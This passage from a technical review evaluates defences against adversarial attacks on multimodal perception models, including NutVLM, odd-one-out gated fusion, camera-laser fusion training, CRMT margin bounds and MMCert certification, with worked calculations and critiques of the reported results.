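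Small differences between the models probably mean little in either study. OmniDrive failed in 71.8% of crosswalk frames in one and 84.4% in the other, although the scenes, speeds and patch sizes were the same. The transfer study ran each combination five times, with 8 to 12 frames per run, and consecutive frames look alike. Its baseline runs had no patch, so they don't show how an ordinary bright advertisement would affect the models. A random or commercial image in the same frame would supply the control that Park and colleagues used.

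### NutVLM, a defence for driving models

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require retraining the driving model. A detector first classifies each image as clean, locally patched or altered all over. If it finds a patch, it covers the patch with grey. If it finds a faint change across the whole image, a second component extends the prompt with words meant to bring the model's attention back to the real scene.

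The main tests applied an existing attack called CADA, at four strengths, to the Dolphins model. The model answered questions about the weather, traffic lights, time of day and other features of driving videos. The score averages accuracy, similarity to reference answers and a grade from another language model.

| Attack strength | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 45.03 | 45.52 | 43.58 | 43.56 | 40.86 |
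| Dolphins with NutVLM | 46.83 | 45.71 | 44.97 | 44.59 | 41.74 |

The defence gained 0.88 points against the strongest attack and 1.80 points on clean videos, so much of its benefit seems to come from better answers in general rather than from resistance to attack. The gain averages 1.06 points over the five columns and 3.83 points in a separate test on traffic signs with patches. The advertised improvement of 4.89% is the sum of these two averages, and neither test showed a gain of that size.

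The average also does not show a loss on a question that matters for safety. At the highest attack strength, the score for traffic lights fell from 59.03 without the defence to 54.77 with it, while the scores for weather and time of day rose.

Some of the other attacks were too weak to test a defence. Of six further attacks on Dolphins, three left its score above the 45.03 it got on clean inputs, so a good score against those three doesn't show whether a defence works.

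Peng and colleagues call CADA adaptive because it was designed for driving models. An adaptive attack is usually one designed against the defence being tested, but CADA predates NutVLM. An attacker who knows how the detector sorts images could look for an altered image that it labels as clean, so that neither remedy is applied. Even without such an attack, the detector mislabels 28% of the driving images.

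The tests score answers to questions and do not include driving decisions. Slow processing would also be an obstacle on the road. The system processed 0.44 frames a second with the prompt correction and 0.46 without it. The correction adds little delay, but at 50 km/h a car would travel about 32 metres between answers.

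## Training fusion to withstand an attacked input

A developer choosing a defence needs to know whether a model's clean inputs can make up for an attacked one, and two studies of object detection reached different conclusions. Yang and colleagues found that one attacked input could ruin the output of a model with three. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that models combining a camera and a laser were more robust than models using either alone.

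### One attacked stream out of three

The driving model that Yang and colleagues attacked takes three inputs from the KITTI recordings: a colour image, a depth image made from laser points, and a depth image estimated from a pair of cameras. Each input has its own encoder, and a fusion layer joins the features before the model predicts bounding boxes. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and ran ten steps of PGD on one input, changing each value by up to 16/256 of its range.

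On clean data, the model's average precision for cars was 93.5 out of 100. It fell to 14.3 when the attacker altered the colour image, and below 4 when the attacker altered either depth image. Detectors given a single clean input scored 92.9 with colour, 87.0 with laser depth and 88.3 with stereo depth. The two clean inputs therefore had enough information to detect cars well, but the fusion layer failed to use it.

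The sentiment model failed in the same way. Replacing one word per sentence reduced its accuracy at telling positive from negative clips from 79.8% to 39.5%, even though the face and voice inputs were clean. Guessing would score 50%, so the new words pushed many answers to the wrong side rather than only removing information.

Averaging the outputs of three single-input detectors did no better, at 12.6 under the image attack. The detectors' scores had no upper limit, so one extreme score could outweigh two correct ones.

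### Finding the odd stream out

The defence that Yang and colleagues propose adds two parts to an existing model. The first is an odd-one-out network, which compares the features of all $k$ streams and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. One probability for each stream estimates the chance that an attacker altered it, and the last estimates the chance that all the streams are clean. The network learns by minimising

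$$-\log o(z)_{k+1} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log o(z_i^*, z_{-i})_i$$

Here $z$ is the set of clean features, $z_i^*$ holds the features of stream $i$ after an attack, $z_{-i}$ holds the clean features of the other streams, and $o(\cdot)_i$ is the network's $i$-th output probability. The first term falls as the network assigns clean inputs a higher probability of being clean. Each term in the sum falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the stream the attacker altered.

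The second part is a gated fusion layer. It contains $k+1$ small networks, each of which combines a different set of streams. Network $e_i$ leaves out stream $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ uses them all. The layer weights their outputs by the probabilities:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i\, e_i(z)$$

Suppose an attacker alters the camera image, and the odd-one-out network gives the camera a probability of 0.9. The small network that ignores the camera then gets 90% of the weight, and the three that use it share the other 10%. If the first scores the right answer 2 points above a wrong one, and the others each score the wrong one 5 points above the right one, the result is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5, or 1.3, and the model is right. At a probability of 0.6, the odd-one-out network still identifies the camera correctly, but the result is −0.8 and the model is wrong. The probability has to be high because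 the networks that use the altered image always keep some weight.

Training begins with a model that already works on clean data, and its encoders stay fixed. For each training example, the procedure computes two losses on the clean inputs, one for detection and one for the task. It then attacks each stream in turn, using the gradient of the whole defended model, and adds the same two losses for each attacked version. Finally, it updates the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers. These contain about 3% of the parameters in the KITTI model, so training takes much less computation. They contain about 65% in the kitchen-video model, so the reduction is smaller there.

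The tests again used attacks that took the defence into account. Yang and colleagues compare their defence with an earlier gated design that was also trained on attacked inputs, and with models that never receive the attacked stream. They call the latter an oracle, because using them amounts to knowing in advance which stream to ignore.

| Car detection on KITTI | Clean | Colour attacked | Laser depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
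|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Earlier gated design | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out defence | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked stream left out | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

| Sentiment on MOSI, two classes | Clean | Voice attacked | Face attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 79.8% | 56.9% | 51.2% | 39.5% |
| Earlier gated design | 78.8% | 69.3% | 64.2% | 59.4% |
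| Odd-one-out defence | 82.0% | 73.2% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| Attacked stream left out | – | 78.6% | 73.4% | 69.8% |

The defence recovered most of the accuracy achievable from the clean streams alone. On the kitchen videos, it raised verb accuracy from near zero to between 46.5% and 48.5%, 1.5 to 7.8 points below the models without the attacked stream.

### What the detector contributes

The odd-one-out network identified the attacked input at least 93% of the time on KITTI and 86% on MOSI, compared with 25% for guessing. On the kitchen videos it recognised an altered image only 73% of the time and wrongly flagged a third of the clean clips. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to how little the inputs overlap. Two depth images of the same road agree closely, but the sound of a kitchen may have little to do with the movement in the picture.

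They also tried an odd-one-out network that guessed at random. On KITTI, the score under the colour attack dropped from 85.1 to 17.9, so detection was essential. On MOSI, random guessing gave 63.0% under the text attack, three points below the full defence, and 74.5% under the voice attack, slightly above the full defence. Most of the recovery in sentiment analysis therefore seems to come from training the fusion layers on attacked features. Detection seems to add a few points for text and about eight for the face.

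The method needs at least three streams, because if there are only two and they disagree, there is no way to tell which one to distrust. It also assumes that an attacker alters only one stream, which may be optimistic for the KITTI model. Its colour and stereo depth images both come from cameras, so one printed pattern might alter both and leave the unaltered laser data as the stream that disagrees with the other two.

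On MOSI, they also tried ordinary adversarial training of the whole model, including the encoders. It scored 69.9% under the text attack, better than the odd-one-out defence, but only 61.2% on clean data against 82.0%. A model cannot be more accurate under the worst possible attack than on clean inputs, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. Either the clean figure is wrong or the attacks were far from the worst available, so this result is weak evidence of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

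### Camera and laser together

Wang, Wu and colleagues built four versions of the YOLOv4 detector to compare fused and single-sensor models directly. They converted the laser points into a depth map aligned with the image. The early-fusion version takes raw colour and depth together as input. The version they call "late" joins features from two encoders, so it is intermediate fusion in this report's terms. On 202 clean frames from the Waymo driving recordings, mean average precision was 0.361 for early fusion, 0.350 for intermediate fusion, 0.322 for the camera-only model and 0.238 for the laser-only model.

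The researchers attacked one sensor at a time, either across the whole input or only inside the boxes around cars. The fused models kept higher scores than a single-sensor model facing the same attack. The advantage was largest for early fusion when the attacker altered the whole image, and for both fused versions when the attacker moved the laser points.

However, beating an attacked camera-only model is a fairly weak test, because a fused model could pass it and still do worse than a detector that ignores the camera. Yang and colleagues found failures by making that second comparison. The laser results also have a simpler explanation than cooperation between sensors. Converting the laser points to a depth map smooths out part of the attack, and Wang, Wu and colleagues suspect that early fusion made little use of the laser, especially on KITTI, where laser attacks hardly affected it.

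### Side effects of training on one sensor

They then tried to improve the models with adversarial training. The training attacks changed pixels by up to 2 brightness levels, moved laser points by up to 0.3 metres, or did both. To save time, they computed each attack with a single gradient step from a random start.

Training early fusion against attacks on the whole image lowered its clean score on Waymo from 0.361 to 0.200 and made it less robust even to image attacks, except at the largest attack sizes, where every model did very badly. Its resistance to laser attacks also dropped sharply. Training against laser attacks helped early fusion withstand attacks on all the laser points, but usually weakened its resistance to image attacks.

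Training on damaged images must have impaired the model's use of clean data, because its clean score of 0.200 is lower than the laser-only model's 0.238. The model may also have come to rely more on the laser, which would make it easier to attack there. In one example, the retrained joined-feature model drew a box far larger than the car. The attacks had targeted the position of the boxes, and the researchers describe the result as overfitting to an attacker who is too strong.

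The table shows clean scores after each kind of training, where the paper gives them as numbers.

| Training attacks | Early fusion, Waymo | Early fusion, KITTI | Joined features, KITTI | Camera only, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.361 | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.441 |
| Whole image | 0.200 | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.346 |
| Image, inside car boxes | – | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.380 |
| All laser points | 0.301 | 0.398 | 0.403 | – |
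| Laser, inside car boxes | 0.338 | 0.412 | 0.417 | – |
| Both sensors, everywhere | – | 0.424 | 0.405 | – |
| Both sensors, inside car boxes | – | 0.446 | 0.428 | – |

The fall to 0.200 is the worst case. On KITTI, the same training lowered early fusion's score on clean data by 0.067 and the camera-only model's by 0.095, so large losses on clean data aren't limited to fusion. The KITTI models started from weights already trained on Waymo, which may have limited their losses. The KITTI test used only 118 images, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

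Training on both sensors at once avoided the worst side effects but brought only a slight gain. Early fusion became somewhat more robust than the original model against attacks on the whole image or all the laser points. Joined features still did worse than the original model under image attacks, and every retrained model did worse than the original when the laser attack stayed inside the car boxes. Confining the training attacks to the car boxes nearly always gave the best joint-training results, even against attacks on the whole input. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* presents joint training as the countermeasure to these side effects, but the original study's results support that only weakly.

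### Why the two studies may disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Yang and colleagues | Wang, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Colour, laser depth, stereo depth | Colour, laser depth |
| Fusion | Joined features, or averaging | Raw inputs, or joined features |
| Change to the image | 16 of 256 levels | A range of sizes; 2 levels in training |
| Change to the laser data | Values in the depth image | Positions of points, in metres |
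| Target of the attack | Box position, object confidence and label | Box position |
| Training before the attack | Each encoder separately, then fusion | Whole model together |
| Test data | KITTI | 202 Waymo and 118 KITTI images |

The most obvious explanation for the disagreement is attack size. Sixteen levels is eight times the training budget that Wang, Wu and colleagues used, and fusion's advantage meant little at their own largest attack sizes, so the two studies might agree if they used the same budget. Separate training may also explain the difference. It produces encoders that can each drive the output alone, which gives an attacker who controls one of them strong influence over the output. Neither explanation has been tested. Settling the matter would require attacking one set of models at several sizes and making each change separately.

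The studies also disagree about early fusion. In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues classified actions from several video frames and attacked one of them. With five frames, joining them as raw input gave 22.5% accuracy under attack, while processing each separately and averaging the outputs gave 67.0%. They attribute this to early mixing, which lets the attacked input affect how the model processes the clean ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that early fusion was more robust than joined features before adversarial training, mainly against whole-image attacks. After adversarial training, there was little difference. Neither result gives a general ranking of fusion designs, partly because frames of one video are near-copies of each other, which suits averaging.

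### A bound based on margins

The third approach starts from a calculation of how large an attack must be to change the answer. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, a different team from the one behind the odd-one-out network, analyse a model with two separate encoders whose features feed one linear classifier. The score lead of the correct label over a rival label splits into a part for each stream:

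$$\text{lead} = c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta$$

The margin $\zeta_m$ measures how far the features of stream $m$ lie on the correct side of the boundary between the two labels. The fusion weight $c_m$ sets how much that margin counts, and $\beta$ is a constant. The number $\tau_m$ limits how fast the margin can change, so an attacker who alters stream $m$ by a Euclidean distance $d_m$ moves the margin by at most $\tau_m d_m$.

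To reach a tie, the attacker must remove the whole lead, so the changes have to satisfy

$$c_1\tau_1 d_1 + c_2\tau_2 d_2 \ge \text{lead}$$

For a given total size $\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}$, the left side is largest when the attacker divides the effort in proportion to the products $c_m\tau_m$. This gives the smallest total change that could possibly cause a tie:

$$\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2} \;\ge\; \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2 + (c_2\tau_2)^2}}$$

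If the attacker can alter only stream 1, the denominator is just $c_1\tau_1$. Yang, Wei and colleagues call this product the stream's vulnerability indicator.

For example, in a model of sound and pictures that relies mainly on sound, the sound might have a fusion weight of 2, a margin of 1.5 and a $\tau$ of 4, while the picture has 1 for all three and $\beta$ is zero. The lead is then 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1, or 4, and the vulnerability indicators are 8 for sound and 1 for the picture. An attack must have a size of at least 4/8, or 0.5, if it changes only the sound, and at least 4 if it changes only the picture. A joint attack needs at least 4/√65, or 0.496, so access to the picture barely helps the attacker.

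The formula gives two ways to raise the joint bound. Doubling the picture's margin raises the lead to 5 and the bound to 0.62. Halving the sound's $\tau$ leaves the lead at 4 but raises the bound to 0.97.

According to the paper, ordinary training tends to worsen these numbers. Once a model can learn easily from one stream, it gains little by learning from the other, whose margin stays small. The easier stream also gets a large fusion weight. If that stream is also very sensitive to small changes, it accounts for most of the model's vulnerability.

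The bound assumes that the model classifies the clean input correctly and that each margin depends on only one stream, which excludes models whose attention mixes streams before the classifier. It covers only the runner-up label, but a label that starts further behind may be easier to reach if its vulnerability indicators are larger. A full guarantee therefore needs the smallest bound over all rival labels. It also needs a true upper limit for $\tau$, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. The joint version pools changes to sound and pixels in one Euclidean budget, although the two have different units.

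### Strengthening the neglected stream

Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) first changes the classifier so that training can improve the margins without disturbing the fusion weights. For each stream, it gives every label a vector in feature space, and these vectors are equal in length and at right angles to each other. A separate adjustable weight sets how much each stream counts towards each label.

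In the first step, the model trains on clean data with an added penalty:

$$\log \sum_{m=1}^{2} \frac{\sum_{k \ne y} e^{s_k^{(m)}}}{e^{s_y^{(m)}}}$$

Here $s_k^{(m)}$ is the score that stream $m$ alone gives label $k$, and $y$ is the correct label. The stream that separates the labels worst contributes most to the sum, so reducing the penalty mostly improves that stream. The second step holds the encoders and directions fixed and adjusts only the weights to raise the bound itself. Neither step requires attacked examples, although a developer can add adversarial training.

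The main test used Kinetics-Sounds, the human-activity dataset that Tian and Xu also used. PGD's Euclidean budget was 0.5 when it altered both streams and 1.0 when it altered one, so the joint column is not directly comparable with the next two columns.

| Training | Clean | Both attacked | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Sound removed | Picture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 26.8% | 11.0% | 61.6% | 23.0% | 48.0% |
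| Adversarial | 65.6% | 50.7% | 36.9% | 63.2% | 26.2% | 48.2% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 46.8% | 32.7% | 68.2% | 59.1% | 56.0% |
| CRMT and adversarial | 76.2% | 60.2% | 46.4% | 69.8% | 62.6% | 54.7% |

CRMT's clearest effect was to improve the model's use of the pictures. With the sound removed, CRMT raised accuracy from 23.0% to 59.1%, so the pictures contained far more evidence than ordinary training had extracted. But the same model scored only 32.7% when an attacker altered the sound. Altered sound could still override the evidence in the pictures, which is the problem that the odd-one-out network addresses.

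Adversarial training alone protected models better than CRMT alone, and combining the two worked best. Under the joint PGD attack, adding CRMT to adversarial training raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on Kinetics-Sounds, but only 0.4 on UCF101 (human actions from images and motion) and 0.5 on VGGSound (everyday sound events).

These attacks were also small. A Euclidean change of 1.0, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, moves each value by about two-thirds of a brightness level. Yang and colleagues allowed each value to change by 16/256 on KITTI, which would permit a Euclidean change of up to about 24 on the same image. The smaller attacks also gave sound and pictures the same numerical budget, and the paper's central observation, that attacks on sound do much more damage, depends on that choice.

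Models can differ in which input they rely on more, even on the same dataset. Tian and Xu found visual input more informative than sound on their version of Kinetics-Sounds, but the jointly trained model in the CRMT study relied more on sound.

The method gave smaller gains on models that don't fit its assumptions. For a transformer that mixes sound and picture throughout, the researchers could use only the first step, and accuracy under the joint attack rose from 32.6% to 34.0%. Despite the word "certifiable", almost all the reported results are accuracies under attack, not certified accuracies.

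### Choosing a defence

If an attacker can reach only one input, the simplest option is to leave that input out. On KITTI, a detector without the colour image scored 90.4, which no attack on that image can lower, compared with 85.1 for the defended three-stream model under attack. Leaving out the image lowers the score on clean data by about three points. In sentiment analysis, leaving out the text lowers the score by ten points, so a trained defence is more attractive there.

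The odd-one-out defence has the strongest results when a model has three or more overlapping inputs and an attacker can alter any one of them, but not two. It also suits developers who lack the resources to retrain large encoders. It is a poor fit for VQA, whose inputs overlap too little, but robust image encoders directly address the weakness in VQA models.

When a model has two inputs, or an attacker may alter several, the evidence favours adversarial training on all the exposed streams. CRMT is worth adding if the encoders are separate and removal tests show that the model underuses one stream. VARMAT's gradient penalty is an alternative that does not need separate encoders, and *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability* combines adversarial training with a curriculum and more efficient ways of generating the attacks. No study has compared these methods on the same model with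 the same budgets, so developers have to compare them on their own application.

After any such training, the tester should attack every stream again, including those the training did not target. The driving results show that a model can become less resistant to attacks on the laser input while it is being trained to resist attacks on the camera input.

### Signs that a defence only appears to work

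A defence may work only against attacks prepared on another model. Yang and colleagues tested an earlier method that joins features after training on attacked inputs. When they altered the kitchen images using a separate image-only model, this method scored 54.5% on verbs, close to the odd-one-out defence's 58.0%. When the attack used each defended model's own gradients, the earlier method scored 22.3% and the odd-one-out defence 48.0%. Wang, Wu and colleagues likewise found that training on image attacks clearly helped against transferred attacks but made early fusion less robust to most direct ones.

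Even an attack with full access may not target every part of the defence. The published attacks on the odd-one-out network raised the task error and affected the detector only through the gate. A tester should also run an attack for more than ten steps with an added term that rewards it when the detector classifies the inputs as clean.

A robustness test that attacks only one input can miss the input the model relies on most. In a CRMT experiment on photographs of food with accompanying text, the researchers ran PGD only on the photographs, and the defended model kept 73.1% accuracy. It scored 7.6% without the text, so the attack had left the dominant input untouched. Replacing words in the text would have been a more revealing test.

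A gated fusion architecture alone is not evidence of protection either. Tian and Xu tested two gated fusion layers without robust training. Under a single-step attack on the audio of their music videos, the model that joined features with a gate scored 45.2%, while the one that joined them without a gate scored 51.9%.

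## Certifying a model by random sub-sampling

Of the defences described so far, only CRMT has a mathematical bound, and that bound requires separate encoders and a linear classifier. MMCert, the method by Wang and colleagues, proves robustness using only the model's predictions, so it works with any kind of fusion. It also covers an attacker who alters every stream at once. However, the model has to decide from a small random part of its input.

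The attack budget is the number of elements, such as pixels, laser points or video frames, that the attacker may change. The attacker may change these elements in any way, for example by replacing a whole video frame with a different face, but must leave the rest unchanged.

### The procedure

For a clip with a face and a voice, the method works as follows.

1. Fix how many elements to keep from each stream.
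2. Draw that many at random from each stream, independently, and blank out the rest.
3. Run the model on what remains and record its label as one vote.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh random draws. The label with the most votes is the prediction.
5. From the votes, compute a lower bound on the winner's true vote share and an upper bound on the runner-up's.
6. Check whether the gap between the two bounds is large enough for the stated attack budget. If it is, the prediction has a certificate.

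A label's true vote share is the share it would get over all possible samples. There are about 111 million ways to choose five video frames out of 108, before counting the choices of sound, so nobody can run them all. The bounds in step 5 account for random variation in which samples are drawn. Wang and colleagues take 100 votes and accept at most one chance in 1,000 that the bounds for a given input are wrong.

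A model trained on complete clips does badly on such fragments, so Wang and colleagues also trained their models on sub-sampled inputs, keeping between 0% and 5% of each stream. The model should also be able to distinguish a blank from a real value. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes the single-image method that MMCert extends, which gives blank pixels a code that no real colour has. Another team's scheme from about the same time filled the gaps with random colours, so the model had no sure way to distinguish them from genuine pixels. That scheme could certify a typical image of a handwritten digit against changes to 4 pixels, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's method.

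### Why overlapping samples give a proof

If the attacker alters 8 of the 108 video frames, a random sample of five will often contain none of them, and the model then receives the same five frames as it would without the attack. The proof depends on how often this happens.

Let stream $i$ have $n_i$ elements, of which the method keeps $k_i$ and the attacker alters $r_i$. The chance that a sample misses every altered element in every stream is

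$$\rho = \prod_{i} \frac{\binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i}}{\binom{n_i}{k_i}}$$

We draw one set of positions and use it to sample both the clean and the attacked input. With probability $\rho$, the two samples are identical, so the model gives both the same label. The labels can differ only in the remaining cases, which have probability $1-\rho$, so no label's vote share can change by more than $1-\rho$.

Let $\underline{p_A}$ be the lower bound on the winner's share before the attack and $\overline{p_B}$ the upper bound on the runner-up's. After the attack, the winner still has at least $\underline{p_A}-(1-\rho)$ and the runner-up has at most $\overline{p_B}+(1-\rho)$. The winner stays ahead if

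$$\underline{p_A} - \overline{p_B} > 2(1-\rho)$$

The full theorem also has two rounding terms, which are negligible here. If $\rho$ is 0.5 or less, the required gap is at least 1, so no model can pass, however many votes the tester collects.

The condition assumes the worst possible model, one that switches from the winner to the runner-up on every sample that contains an altered element. Real models seldom do this, so an input that fails the check may still be safe. In Levine and Feizi's tests on handwritten digits, half of the images were classified correctly and certified against changes to at least 8 pixels, while an actual attack had to alter a median of 31. The true limit for a typical image presumably lies between the two, since a stronger attack might need fewer than 31.

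### A worked certificate for an emotion clip

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, the acted emotion recordings, using Chumachenko and colleagues' attention-based fusion model. MMCert kept 5 of each clip's 108 video frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio elements. They report that it guaranteed a correct prediction for more than 40% of test clips when the attacker could alter eight elements in each stream. The calculation below applies the paper's theorem to these settings but is not in the paper.

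The chances of missing all the altered elements are

$$\rho_{\text{video}} = \frac{\binom{100}{5}}{\binom{108}{5}} \approx 0.675, \qquad \rho_{\text{audio}} = \frac{\binom{79{,}372}{1{,}000}}{\binom{79{,}380}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.904$$

Multiplying them gives $\rho \approx 0.610$, so the required gap is 2 × 0.390, or 0.78.

The best possible result from 100 votes is that all of them agree. The permitted error of 0.001 covers the bounds for all the labels, so each gets an equal part. With eight labels, this gives

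$$\underline{p_A} = \left(\frac{0.001}{8}\right)^{1/100} \approx 0.914$$

If the true share were below 0.914, 100 unanimous votes would occur less than once in 8,000 attempts. The same calculation limits the runner-up's share to 0.086, so the proven gap is 0.914 − 0.086, or about 0.83. That exceeds the required 0.78, so the clip passes.

Wang and colleagues list only seven emotions, but the total of 60 clips per actor requires a neutral tone as an eighth. With seven labels, the proven gap would still round to 0.83.

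| Elements altered in each stream | Chance of missing them all | Required gap | 100 unanimous votes | 1,000 unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.43 | passes | passes |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.78 | passes | passes |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.86 | fails | passes |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.93 | fails | passes |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.99 | fails | fails |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.06 | fails | fails |

Certifying against eleven altered elements would take about 3,100 unanimous votes, and no number of votes could certify against twelve. The figures the paper reports agree with the table, since certified accuracy had fallen to zero at ten altered elements.

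At eight, certification allows at most one dissenting vote, which lowers the proven gap to 0.781, just above the required 0.779. The 40% figure is therefore impressive in one respect, because on those clips the model gave the right answer from nearly every small random sample of frames and sound.

A tester who reimplements the method should be careful with the runner-up's bound, because the formula printed in the paper is undefined when the runner-up has no votes and too low when it has a few. The standard Clopper–Pearson bound for a proportion gives the 0.086 used above.

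The certificate also applies only to an ideal version of the model, which returns the label that would win over all possible samples. A deployed system counts a limited number of votes, as Levine and Feizi point out for their own method. In the example, the correct label is guaranteed a true share of at least 0.524 after the attack, so a rival could have as much as 0.476. In that worst case, a fresh count of 100 votes would put the rival ahead about 28% of the time. Levine and Feizi let the model abstain when the top shares are too close. Counting more votes also helps, but a developer who certifies with many votes and deploys with few loses part of the protection.

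### The comparison with pooled sampling

Wang and colleagues compared MMCert with an extension of Levine and Feizi's method, which they call randomized ablation. The extension puts the video frames and audio elements in a single list of 79,488 elements and keeps 3,000 at random, regardless of which stream they come from. With eight altered elements per stream, it certified 0% of clips, compared with more than 40% for MMCert.

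The pooled method would have scored 0% with any model, because it has to allow for 16 altered elements anywhere in the list. A sample misses all of them with a probability of 0.540, so the required gap is 0.92, which is too large to prove with 100 votes.

Levine and Feizi's own test, which the comparison used, is slightly easier to pass because it needs a bound only for the winner. A prediction passes if the winner's proven share minus $1-\rho$ exceeds 0.5. With 100 unanimous votes, the result is 0.933 − 0.460 = 0.473, which fails. With 1,000, it is 0.993 − 0.460 = 0.533, which passes. Levine and Feizi normally used 10,000 samples.

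Part of the difference between 40% and 0% therefore comes from using only 100 votes. With that number, the baseline can certify at most seven altered elements per stream, and the paper's example has eight. With unlimited votes and a perfectly consistent model, the baseline could certify up to nine and MMCert up to eleven. Wang and colleagues tested MMCert with 20, 100 and 1,000 votes and found that certified accuracy rose with the number of votes, but they did not run the same test on the baseline.

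MMCert probably has a real advantage on these clips, because pooling gives a video frame the same chance of being selected as a tiny piece of sound. The pooled sample contains four video frames on average, but the number varies, and about 1.6% of samples contain none. A model that depends on the face will sometimes get those samples wrong, which makes near-unanimous votes harder to reach. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute part of MMCert's lead to sampling a fixed number of elements from each input. Running both methods with several thousand votes would show how large the advantage is.

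### What eight audio elements amount to

The paper calls its audio elements "audio frames", but each is almost certainly one sound sample, a single number in the waveform, rather than a short stretch of sound. Each 3.6-second clip has 79,380 elements, or 22,050 per second, which is a standard sampling rate for digital audio.

Eight audio samples last 0.36 milliseconds in total. Eight video frames, at 30 a second, last 0.27 seconds, more than 700 times as long. The attacker can choose any eight samples and make them as loud as the format allows, but this adds at most a few clicks. PGD normally attacks speech by adding faint noise to the whole recording, which changes nearly all 79,380 samples and far exceeds the budget.

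The certificate is not much stronger if the attacker alters only the sound. By the same arithmetic, 100 unanimous votes can then certify up to 42 altered sound samples, or 1.9 milliseconds. If the attacker alters only the video, the same number of votes can certify up to ten altered frames. The method therefore offers useful protection against tampering with a few video frames but hardly any against tampering with the voice.

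It is also unclear how much the certified model uses the voice. The original model by Chumachenko and colleagues computes ten measures of the sound's frequency content, and a sample that keeps one value in 79 may leave little of the speaker's tone to measure. If so, the votes depend mainly on the face. Wang and colleagues do not report certified accuracy for a face-only version, which would settle the question.

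### Certifying every pixel of a road image

A freespace detector labels each pixel, so MMCert takes a separate vote for each one. Each run of the model on a sub-sampled pair of images labels all the pixels at once, so the same runs can be used for every vote.

Certifying an image pixel by pixel is difficult because it requires so many claims, 465,750 for an image of 375 by 1,242 pixels. If each pixel had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly certified, the image might contain more than 460 false certificates. The simplest remedy is to permit a one in 1,000 chance of error for the whole image and divide it equally among the pixels, which leaves each a chance of about two in a billion. Certifying any pixel then requires very strong evidence.

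Wang and colleagues use a less wasteful rule, the Holm–Bonferroni method. For each pixel, they compute $\alpha_j^*$, the smallest error chance at which that pixel passes the gap test. They sort the pixels from the smallest value to the largest and compare the value in position $j$ with

$$\frac{\alpha}{n + 1 - j}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error for the whole image and $n$ is the number of pixels. The limit becomes looser as $j$ grows. At the first pixel that exceeds its limit, the method stops and certifies only the pixels before it.

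If four pixels have p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.02, and the permitted error is 0.001, their limits are 0.00025, 0.00033, 0.0005 and 0.001, so the first three pixels pass. Dividing the error equally would set a limit of 0.00025 for every pixel and certify only the first two. Under either rule, the chance that an image contains any false certificate is at most 0.001.

The scores then count every pixel without a correct certificate as an error. If $TP$ is the number of drivable pixels with a correct certificate, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the remaining pixels that the model labelled drivable and not drivable, then

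$$\text{certified IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Certified IoU can look poor even when most of the image is certified. Suppose 100,000 pixels are drivable, the model labels the whole image correctly, and 90% of the drivable pixels and 90% of the non-drivable pixels are certified. Certified pixel accuracy is 90%, but certified IoU is only 90,000/136,575, or 66%, because the denominator includes 36,575 uncertified non-drivable pixels, such as sky and wall, as well as all the drivable ones. Certified IoU is not comparable with another model's ordinary IoU, which counts only observed errors.

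### Results on KITTI Road

Wang and colleagues applied MMCert to SNE-RoadSeg, the model that combines colour and depth. KITTI Road has only 289 labelled images, which they split into 231 for training and 58 for testing. In the main setting, MMCert kept 9,000 colour pixels (about 2%) and 1,000 depth pixels (about 0.2%) from each pair of images. The pooled baseline kept 10,000 pixels from the two images combined. MMCert scored higher on certified pixel accuracy, F-score (a measure similar to IoU) and IoU at every combination of budgets they tried.

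The theorem limits those budgets. At the main setting, $\rho$ falls below one half when the attacker alters 32 pixels in each image, so even unlimited votes cannot certify more than 31 pixels per image. The table gives this limit for several settings, assuming unlimited, unanimous votes. These figures are also calculated from the theorem and are not reported in the paper.

| Pixels kept (colour + depth) | Equal budgets | Four times as many depth pixels altered | Four times as many colour pixels altered |
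|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 + 1,000 | 31 + 31 | 24 + 96 | 32 + 8 |
| 7,500 + 2,500 | 32 + 32 | 18 + 72 | 36 + 9 |
| 5,000 + 5,000 | 32 + 32 | 12 + 48 | 48 + 12 |
| 4,000 + 6,000 | 32 + 32 | 11 + 44 | 56 + 14 |
| Pooled, 10,000 in total | 32 + 32 | 12 + 48 | 48 + 12 |

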